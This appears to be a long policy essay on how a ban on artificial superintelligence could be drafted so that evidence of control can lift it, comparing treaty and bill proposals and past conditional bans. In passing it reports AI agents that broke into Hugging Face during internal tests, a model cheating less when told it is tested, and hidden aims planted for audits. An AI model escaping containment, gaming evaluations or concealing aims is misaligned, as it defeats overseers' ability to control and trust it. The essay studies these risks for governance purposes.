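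Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could lose a company's goodwill and still fund its work. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and that it has too few people for the job.

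METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May and again in November, which partly addresses this concern, but nobody can tell whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. METR also needs access from the companies to do this work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them however much money it has.

The right to publish has improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text of the October misalignment review. For the November assessments, it could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether they affected its findings. Without that right, readers would have seen the range of estimates without knowing that METR's best evidence was missing. The process would improve further if someone other than the company, such as a regulator or a court, decided whether a redaction is justified.

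When METR found in May that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, it could publish its objections but had no power to stop the company from training or using a model. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't send its supervisor away, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change what it does. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

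The US government has begun to ask for outside auditing, but not for auditors with such powers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor can usually replace it.

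## How could a ban be written so that evidence can lift it?

Auditors invited by a company can't forbid it to build anything, so a ban requires governments to pass a law or sign a treaty. If the ban is meant to end once the evidence is good enough, its text has to specify what is banned, what would end the ban, who decides, and on what evidence. It also has to specify who bears the burden of proof, because that determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

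Several drafts now exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full treaty text. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. Anthony Aguirre has proposed licences that become harder to get as systems become more capable. Anthropic has circulated a bill that would let companies build a model unless the government persuaded a court to block it.

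| Proposal | What it bans | What would end the ban | Who decides | Who has to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Superintelligence, and training runs above 10²⁴ operations | An amendment, with no stated standard of evidence | The US and China together | The developer |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence and its "precursors" | A new law | Congress | Prosecutors |
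| Sanders and Casar's pause | Other advanced AI development | A new department with rules in place | The department | The developer, once there are rules |
| Sobel's bill | AI able to overpower or evade the British authorities | No condition in Sobel's published case for it | Parliament | Prosecutors |
| Aguirre's licences | Systems above a limit on computation | An international agreement to raise the limit | Governments | The developer |
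| Anthropic's bill | Nothing in advance | (No ban to end) | A court | The government |

### A treaty that counts operations

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft from 2023, had already proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues go into much more detail. They would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

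The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical body access to its code and training data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years for 10²⁴. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a monitored facility, so a developer couldn't quickly train a prohibited model without being monitored. The limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

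Scher and colleagues want the treaty to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but its articles on thresholds, revision and duration include no way to show this. The treaty has no end date. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, and the US and China could amend the text if both agreed. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details "open to debate". These conditions include a strong alignment research field with years of successes, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring.

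The years of successes are the most useful of these conditions because outsiders could check them. But those successes would be with systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and the treaty would prevent researchers from trying the methods on larger models.

Evidence could also lead to looser limits without ending the treaty. The technical body may test models that developers train within the limits and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change. It may also authorise larger runs for particular purposes, including safety evaluations. The treaty doesn't state what result would justify a higher threshold, or how much higher it could go.

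Either the US or China could veto any such change. This protects the ban against commercial pressure, but a government whose companies were behind could use its veto to keep the ban in place however good the evidence was. A veto can also weaken the treaty by blocking a lower threshold. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued despite the treaty's restrictions on research, after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as one of about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

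### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The American bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development temporarily, as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

No evidence could lift the permanent ban. A developer who could prove that a superintelligence was under control would still face up to 20 years in prison for building it. Yet Sanders defends the ban as one on systems "that humanity cannot fully control". The mismatch arises because the ban defines superintelligence only by its abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines it as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would become conditional if Congress limited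 the definition to systems whose developers hadn't shown that people could control them.

The pause would end when a new federal agency was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The government could meet this institutional condition without anyone learning anything new about controlling AI. It could also fail to meet it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a later Congress refusing to fund the agency, and the pause would then continue even if the evidence of control were excellent.

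Evidence would matter only after the pause. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The agency would decide what they had to show. Approval before public release would come too late to prevent some harms, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal tests.

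In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, according to its page *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) gave 8 September as its introduction date. The bill covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It would also restrict precursors and require the government to seek a global ban. Bills like this one, which individual members introduce without government support, rarely become law.

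In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. According to the article, Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI safety by debate and was until recently chief scientific officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. "Yet" implies that the time to build it could come, but Sobel doesn't say what would show that it had.

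### Licences that expire

*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) separates what governments should prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they should manage, the powerful general AI that already exists. Aguirre wants prohibitions to be defined as crisply as possible and to be enforceable in practice. Management depends more on strong institutions because it involves many grey areas.

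Under Aguirre's licensing tiers, the more a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, the more its developer must show before regulators approve it. Systems above a set limit on computation are prohibited until governments agree internationally to raise the limit. Unlike a single ban, the tiers would give regulators and developers experience with safety cases for weaker systems before anyone applied to build a stronger one. But governments could agree to raise the limit for commercial or military reasons, without evidence that the stronger systems can be controlled.

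Aguirre also suggests building the licence into the chips. A chip could do a set amount of computation and then stop until it received new permission. If it needed permission every hour, a regulator could shut a model down by not renewing the permission. Under an ordinary licence, officials have to decide to intervene, and then win in court while the model keeps running.

Such chips would have to resist tampering by their owners, who might be governments. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand covert attacks by a capable state. Until then, their treaty relies on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips.

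### Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?

Under Anthropic's bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

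Evidence about control is usually inconclusive, so the burden of proof would decide most applications. Suppose evaluators order a model to stop in 300 drills and it halts every time. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it fails to stop less than 1% of the time. If the developer has to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the model stays banned. If the government instead has to show that a catastrophe is imminent, it can't, and the developer may go ahead.

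There is a good argument for putting this burden on the state. A regulator that approves a dangerous system will be blamed for the harm, but nobody can identify the patients who died because it refused a useful one. An agency with complete discretion might therefore refuse nearly everything. It might also use its licences to favour particular companies. Having to convince a judge would limit both.

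But the company usually has most of the evidence. METR could show that Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was accelerating its research only because it had seen the private version. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because few judges would have called a catastrophe imminent when a team at OpenAI noticed unapproved internet access, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A court order also has to come while people can still stop the system, so this approach suits a faulty chatbot much better than a superintelligence.

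A law could divide the burden of proof. The government would have to show that a model had crossed a capability threshold, something evaluators can often measure. The developer would then have to show that the risk was low enough.

Under a criminal ban, prosecutors normally have to prove every part of an offence, so a developer charged under the American or British bill could argue that its system wasn't quite a superintelligence. MIRI's treaty avoids this argument by presuming that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the model can do.

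Another American bill would require developers to have their systems tested. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a federal programme with classified evaluations, attempts to trick models into misbehaving, and blind tests. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The summary doesn't mention any result that a system must achieve, so a developer might comply even if its system did badly on every test. The programme could still produce the evidence that a stricter law would need.

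### Can a law define what it bans?

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

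This is a strong objection to the wording, because developers and courts could argue for years about whether the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The phrase "could lead to" is worse, because it would cover almost any advance in AI.

It is a weaker objection to banning precursors at all. A law that applied only once a system was clearly a superintelligence would apply too late, so any useful ban has to start earlier and will cover some harmless systems. Speed limits also apply to careful drivers, because the police can measure speed much more easily than danger. MIRI's treaty defines superintelligence vaguely, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors would count operations instead of having to apply that definition.

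Counting operations also has a weakness, because newer models gain much of their ability from long reasoning after training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could undermine their limits. A better rule would probably combine a limit on computation with tests of particular abilities, and let officials update both.

### How would anyone know that scientists agree?

A law can't easily refer to a "broad scientific consensus" without defining it. One way to measure consensus would be to survey AI researchers on whether superintelligence would be safe, but the answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues varied with the wording of the question. The law would also need a threshold. A few determined sceptics could keep the ban forever if it required unanimity, while a simple majority could end the ban even if 49% of experts expected a catastrophe. Many of the people who know most about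 these systems also work for the companies that want permission to build superintelligence.

A legislature could avoid some of this by asking scientists narrower questions. Panel members' temperaments matter much less when they are deciding whether two teams have replicated an experiment, or whether a proof covers the chips in a particular data centre, than when they are deciding whether superintelligence is safe. The law could also require dissenters to say what result would change their minds, which would give researchers something to work on. Who sits on the panel would still matter a great deal, so no single government or company should choose the members.

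### Would a ban block the research that could lift it?

How much safety research a ban allows depends on its details, and MIRI's treaty would allow a lot. Researchers could keep studying the 50 to 100 models that had each taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train by mid-2025, and could also train them further. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment, so researchers could train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 24 billion more fragments before reaching 10²² operations and needing permission. With permission, they could use up to 10²³ operations to train an older model further, or about 240 billion fragments for Llama 3.3 70B. Auditing exercises like the one by Sheshadri and colleagues, who planted aims in copies of that model, almost certainly need far less.

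Some research would suffer. The treaty restricts better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly increase a model's capabilities, and a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably may also make them more capable. Officials would have to decide case by case whether to prohibit such work or allow it under monitoring. Researchers would also be unable to test whether a safety method that worked on one generation of models works on the next, unless the technical body used its power to authorise larger training runs.

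The American bill could do more damage. Roll Call reports that its precursor traits include the ability to deceive humans. Deception researchers train models to deceive to check whether their tools detect it. Read literally, a ban on possessing such models would outlaw some of the best experiments on control. A conditional ban needs an explicit exemption for this work, with rules on security and on how capable the models may be.

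Scher and colleagues also argue against relying on a short pause in the hope that AI could soon do the alignment research itself. They say early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. They add that a treaty allowing a long halt can end early, whereas a five-year treaty may expire before the work is done.

### Would rivals comply?

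The Washington Examiner opinion article *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* argues that a moratorium makes no sense because China isn't slowing down. Supporters of a ban partly agree. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause for this reason.

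A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, replies that no state benefits if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. That is true if governments believe that nobody could control it. President Trump apparently doesn't believe this, since he said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The reply also becomes weaker as safety research succeeds. If one government privately concludes that its scientists have found a reliable method of control, it has a reason to leave the agreement and build first. Good evidence could therefore end a ban by prompting one country to race ahead on results that nobody else has checked. Governments could reduce this danger by sharing safety results as they appear and lifting the ban for everyone at the same time.

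Treaties can also make cheating harder. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which a few companies make. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the parties would track these chips, protect whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and give up its large groups of chips or make them unusable. As a last resort, the others could sabotage or bomb its data centres.

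Even so, the draft has a significant gap. Surprise inspections require the agreement of the whole council, which at first would consist of the US and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites, which are good ways to find a data centre that draws as much power as a city but poor ways to find 20 people working on an algorithm.

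### An illustrative lifting clause

None of these proposals contains a rule specifying what evidence would be enough to permit building superintelligence. The following clause is an invented example of such a rule, and its numbers are open to argument.

> 1. Nobody may train or run a system above the capability threshold without a licence.
> 2. The licensing panel may approve a system only if it is 95% confident that the chance of all licensed systems together causing a permanent loss of human control is below one in 100 million per year.
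> 3. The applicant must provide a safety case that includes:
>    - a proof that the chips and software will stop every copy within a minute of a valid order;
>    - tests in which the rate of misbehaviour changes by less than one percentage point when evaluators tell the system that it is in a test;
>    - an inspection by a method that has found at least 95 of 100 hidden aims planted by other people;
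>    - predictions of how the safety methods would perform, published before training, that proved accurate for the last three generations of systems.
> 4. Two teams with no financial ties to the applicant must repeat the main results, with full access to the system. One team must try to show that the system is dangerous. A levy on all developers pays for both teams.
> 5. Approval requires the votes of 12 of the panel's 15 members. The government may refuse a licence that the panel has approved but may not grant one that the panel has rejected.
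> 6. A licence covers one system in one setting, beginning with a sealed data centre. The next system may use at most 1.8 times as much computation in training.
> 7. A licence lapses after 30 days unless the panel renews it. It ends at once if any copy fails to stop, runs outside the licensed setting or obstructs its overseers, or if a main result turns out to be wrong. The ban then applies again without a new decision.

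The limit in paragraph 2 comes from Stuart Russell. It covers all licensed systems together because 20 companies that each just met the limit would create 20 times the permitted risk. If 20 systems shared the limit equally, each would have to stay below one in 2 billion.

In his debate with Max Tegmark, Dean Ball asked what affirmative statements a developer could make about such a general system. Paragraph 3 gives a partial answer. Two examples are "this software stops every copy within a minute" and "this method found 95 of 100 planted aims". Paragraph 2 is the kind of high-level result that Tegmark wanted, and the difficulty is in getting from such statements to that result. If an applicant can't do it, paragraph 5 leaves the ban in force, and the applicant may come back later, as Tegmark proposed.

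The automatic return in paragraph 7 matters because officials would find it hard to withdraw a system that banks and hospitals had come to rely on. Aguirre's metered chips could enforce it. But a sudden shutdown might kill people, so hospitals would have to keep a way of working without the system. Developers would have a strong reason to hide failures that could end their licence, so independent evaluators would have to run the monitoring. The law could also reduce the penalties for developers who reported problems promptly.

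### Where today's evidence would fall short

With a lot of work, engineers could probably meet the requirement for a proven stop mechanism by building on methods like those behind the HACMS quadcopter. For replication, outside teams need money and access more than new science.

Claude Fable 5.2 would fail the requirement on testing. In peralice's experiment, telling the model that the task was a test lowered its rate of cheating by 27 percentage points. The requirement also has a loophole, because a system that recognised every test without help would behave the same whether or not evaluators told it that it was being tested, and so would pass. To close the loophole, evaluators would have to compare the tests with records of real use, which don't exist for a system that nobody has used yet.

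Current inspection methods would fail too. Even with the best tool, the investigator in the exercise by Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded in only 58% of runs. If a model were as likely as not to have a hidden aim, a clean result from a method that found 95% of such aims and never raised a false alarm would still leave about a 5% chance of one. An aim that developed throughout a model's training might also be harder to find than one that researchers planted.

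Developers could start publishing predictions now. But if each generation counts as an independent trial, a method that makes three accurate predictions in a row could still fail on up to 63% of generations, at 95% confidence.

An applicant could therefore satisfy every requirement in paragraph 3 and still be far from meeting the limit in paragraph 2. The panel would have to reject the application, and the conditional ban would in practice work like a permanent one until the science improved. A legislature could raise the limit to one in 1,000 per year, but nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would meet even that limit.

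The clause would work better for weaker systems. If evaluators could show that a model couldn't escape from a sealed data centre however hard it tried, the panel could approve it without knowing its aims, and the next application could build on the results. Once a system might be able to escape, the panel would have to rely on evidence about its aims instead. The automatic return of the ban would also be a weaker safeguard, because withdrawing a licence doesn't stop a copy already running on somebody else's chips.

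## What happened to earlier bans that evidence was meant to lift?

Governments or scientists have imposed conditional bans on nuclear plants, whaling, two kinds of biological research and an airliner. Three of these five bans ended, though one has since come back in another form. The other two are still in force after 40 years or more.

| Ban | Condition for lifting it | Evidence offered | Who decided | Outcome |
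|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants in California (1976) | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste | Plans for a repository that never opened | State energy commission, subject to a veto by the legislature | Still in force |
| Commercial whaling (agreed 1982) | A scientific assessment, then reconsideration | A method for setting safe catches | Three-quarters of the governments voting | Still in force |
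| Some recombinant DNA experiments (1974) | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to stop organisms spreading | Weakened bacteria, sealed laboratories and, later, tests on mice | The scientists, then their main US funder | Replaced by graded rules, which officials later relaxed |
| US funding for gain-of-function research (2014) | A new government policy | A study of risks and benefits | The White House and the health department | Lifted in 2017; a new pause began in 2025 |
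| Boeing 737 MAX (2019) | Correction of the faults behind two crashes | New software, flight tests and pilot training | Each country's aviation regulator | Back in service from 2020 |

### Nuclear plants in California

California's condition is more exact than "broad scientific consensus". *Section 25524.2* (LegalFix, 2019) bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanent waste disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. Either house of the legislature then has 100 legislative days to reject the finding. If the commission reconsiders and reaches the same conclusion, both houses must pass a law to block the finding. If legislators do nothing, the commission may start approving plants.

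Nobody has used this procedure, because the commission has never made the finding. In January 1978 it told the legislature that it could not yet make it, and three utilities asked it to reconsider. The commission refused, saying that the decision was merely advisory and that it anticipated significant federal developments in the near future (order enclosed by Ryan, 1978, *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*). Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository, and the federal government was supposed to start accepting spent fuel by 1998. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) blames the programme's troubles on legal and technical challenges, poor management and licensing delays. It adds that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists.

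California's law doesn't require a finished repository, or a test of one over its full working life. Nobody could complete such a test before approving a repository, because the waste stays radioactive for thousands of years. The law's condition is hard to meet because the companies that wanted to build reactors could neither open a repository nor approve one. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, but Finnish approval wouldn't count in California.

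The utilities challenged the ban by arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources* (1983) because the justices accepted California's explanation that its purpose was economic rather than safety-related. Without permanent disposal, storage pools might fill up and force reactors to close, which would make them a poor investment. Federal regulators had the same incomplete evidence but went on licensing reactors while the disposal problem remained unsolved.

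In February 2026 California assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill that would have allowed reactor designs federally licensed since 2005 (Bloomberg Government, *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch*, 2026). By May lawmakers had reduced it to a study (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). The governor signed that version in September, and the ban remains (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026). Calderon complained, in remarks quoted in the committee's analysis, that state agencies had left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 energy modelling because of the ban. A ban can therefore discourage people from collecting information that would help them decide whether to keep it.

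### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Under its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, the IWC would assess the ban's effects by 1990 and "consider modification" of the ban, but it was free to reject any change.

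The IWC's scientists then spent more than eight years on a method for setting safe catches, designed to work with the poor data they expected to have. Its main rules, according to the Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, were that whalers could take nothing from a population below 54% of its pre-hunting size, and that quotas would let populations grow to more than 70% of that size.

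The scientific committee's roughly 100 members backed the method unanimously. In 1993 the IWC declined to adopt it, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned, saying the IWC's reasons were "nothing to do with science". A letter in The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, replied that the committee's conclusions from computer simulations were not yet established outside the committee.

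The International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted the method a year later. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) says that the main scientific component of a system for managing whaling was complete, but that governments still had to agree on inspections. Inspections were needed because a safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if whalers can exceed it and lie about their catches. The IWC had learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

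Negotiators spent the next 12 years on questions such as how many observers to put on ships, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales, and who would pay. According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, they also disagreed about whether completing the rules should lead to lifting the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed a set of rules that would have ended the ban. The proposal received 23 votes in favour and 29 against, short of the 39 needed for a three-quarters majority. The following year the negotiators reported an impasse.

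Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018) reports that the members voted 40 to 27 to reaffirm the ban. They also defeated another Japanese proposal that year, and Japan left the next year. In *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan’s Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), the Government of Japan promised to hunt only in its own waters, only species that the IWC's scientists had found abundant, and within limits calculated by the IWC's method. Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the latest attempt to reopen the question failed in October 2026, when Grenada withdrew a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales.

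Some governments oppose whaling however many whales there are, so better evidence about whale numbers couldn't change their votes. That position is legitimate, but under the 1982 text, scientific advice was supposed to guide the decision.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, might spread cancer if it carried a gene from a tumour virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on putting DNA from animal viruses into them. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading.

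The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. Low-risk experiments would need only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones would need sealed rooms with filtered air. A few seemed too dangerous to do with the precautions then available. The scientists also wanted to use bacteria so weakened that they couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

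Nobody had shown the experiments were safe. The participants had only estimated the risks, and many of them wanted to do the experiments themselves. But their approach let researchers gather evidence, starting with the cheapest and safest work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into binding rules for its grants. The rules required that, in one class of weakened bacteria, no more than one in 100 million be able to keep the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions.

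NIH scientists also tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory. The results, published in 1979, showed that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. This was good evidence because the experiment could have shown the opposite, but it covered only one virus and one kind of bacterium. NIH relaxed its rules in several steps from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments of this kind needed only modest precautions.

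### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. In the controversial ones, researchers make a virus deadlier or more contagious to learn how it might evolve naturally. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause would last until a public deliberation produced a new policy, so it could end without anyone learning whether the experiments were safe.

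As part of the deliberation, the government commissioned a study of the risk. It ran to more than 1,000 pages, but data on human error in laboratories were so poor that it mostly compared risks with one another instead of estimating their absolute size. Individual scientists who gave absolute figures disagreed enormously. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of starting a pandemic at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each laboratory in each year of work on a contagious, deadly flu virus. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had done some of the best-known experiments, calculated that such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is about three million times Fouchier's upper limit.

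The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposed experiments. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether there was a safer way to learn the same thing. Answering these questions still depended on the judgements that experts disagreed about. The department sent only a handful of projects through the review in the following years.

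The Covid-19 pandemic and the argument over whether it began with a laboratory accident revived the dispute. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to stop federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and to suspend it elsewhere until the government had replaced that policy. The order set a 120-day deadline for the replacement, which passed in September 2025 without one. As before, the pause was to end when a new policy was in place, so it could run past its planned end just because officials hadn't finished writing the policy.

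### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. It was meant to act when the nose rose too high, but it relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings. A single fault could therefore lead to a catastrophe, even though aviation rules are supposed to rule that out.

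The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020 under specific conditions. The new software had to compare readings from two sensors and do nothing if they disagreed by more than 5.5 degrees. It could push the nose down only once each time the nose rose too high, and never so hard that a pilot couldn't pull it back up. Boeing also had to separate some wiring, and airlines had to test the sensors on every aircraft, make a flight without passengers and train pilots in a simulator. The FAA ran its own test flights.

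The FAA had no list like this when it grounded the plane, because investigators hadn't yet established what was wrong. It could write the list only after investigators had recovered the flight recorders and engineers had reviewed the design. Other regulators decided for themselves when to let the plane fly again. European officials did their own review and allowed flights from January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

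In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had failed to reinstall four bolts. The accident was unrelated to MCAS. The FAA had good evidence that Boeing had fixed the faults it knew about, but this wasn't evidence that the plane or the factory had no others.

### What made the difference?

At first sight, bans seem to end when their condition names a specific fix, as with the 737 MAX, and to stay when it depends on general agreement, as with whaling, or on another body's approval, as in California. Some bans end when officials adopt a procedure, without proof of safety, as with gain-of-function research and, at first, recombinant DNA.

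The first part of this pattern rests mostly on one case, and California is evidence against it, because a demonstrated way to dispose of waste is also a specific fix. The better explanation is that Boeing could do the work its condition required, whereas Californian utilities couldn't. Similarly, the biologists who wanted to resume their experiments could breed weaker bacteria and build sealed rooms. Whaling countries could supply the science and perhaps the inspections, but they couldn't make other governments want whaling. The government that paused gain-of-function research could end the pause by finishing its own paperwork.

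Whaling also fits the pattern less well than it seems to, because the scientists agreed unanimously. The IWC had no rule that connected their agreement to a decision. It needed a three-quarters majority to raise the catch limits from zero, so the ban continued whenever governments failed to agree. California chose the opposite default for the last step, where plants can go ahead if the legislature does nothing, but the process never reached that step. A conditional ban needs a condition that somebody can meet and a rule for what happens when they do.

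Money probably also mattered. The 737 MAX's grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, and many airlines were waiting for planes. Recombinant DNA promised new medicines and a new industry. By contrast, few countries depended on whaling, and American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s. The bans that ended were ones that influential people badly wanted to end, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of how the conditions were worded. The commercial and military pressure to lift a ban on superintelligence would be far greater, so such a ban might be more likely to end too early than to last too long.

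A lasting ban is not necessarily a failure. If nobody has shown how to dispose of nuclear waste, California's ban is working as intended. Whether the ban is wise depends on what the state loses by not building reactors.

### How far do these cases apply to superintelligence?

The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions most like the whaling commission's. Even if developers produced excellent evidence of control and a panel of scientists unanimously accepted it, the second condition, "strong public buy-in", could keep the ban in place, because many people might not want even a controllable superintelligence. A democracy is entitled to make that choice, but the law should state openly that evidence of control is necessary but not sufficient, so that researchers don't discover this after a decade of work, as Hammond did.

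The cases also show why outsiders have to check the evidence themselves. The Soviet Union falsified its whaling records, and Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA's experts about MCAS. AI developers could also be tempted to falsify evidence or deceive regulators.

The most important weakness in the comparison with AI is that people could gather most of the earlier evidence in small steps and recover from mistakes. One rule allowed at most one weakened bacterium in 100 million to preserve its inserted DNA. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300 million trials without a failure, and a millilitre of dense culture can contain more bacteria than that. Stuart Russell's proposed limit for superintelligence is also one in 100 million, but it applies per year to the whole world, which can't be put through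 hundreds of millions of trials. Bacteria also can't recognise a test and behave differently during it, as a smarter-than-human AI might.

The other bans allowed for mistakes too. Regulators could try out Boeing's software with test pilots before any passengers boarded. If a whaling quota was too high, the IWC could cut it the next year, and the population might recover. California's law even allows for a repository from which people could later retrieve the waste. After two terrible accidents, the FAA could still ground every plane and learn what to fix. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no one to investigate what went wrong and no way to shut it down.

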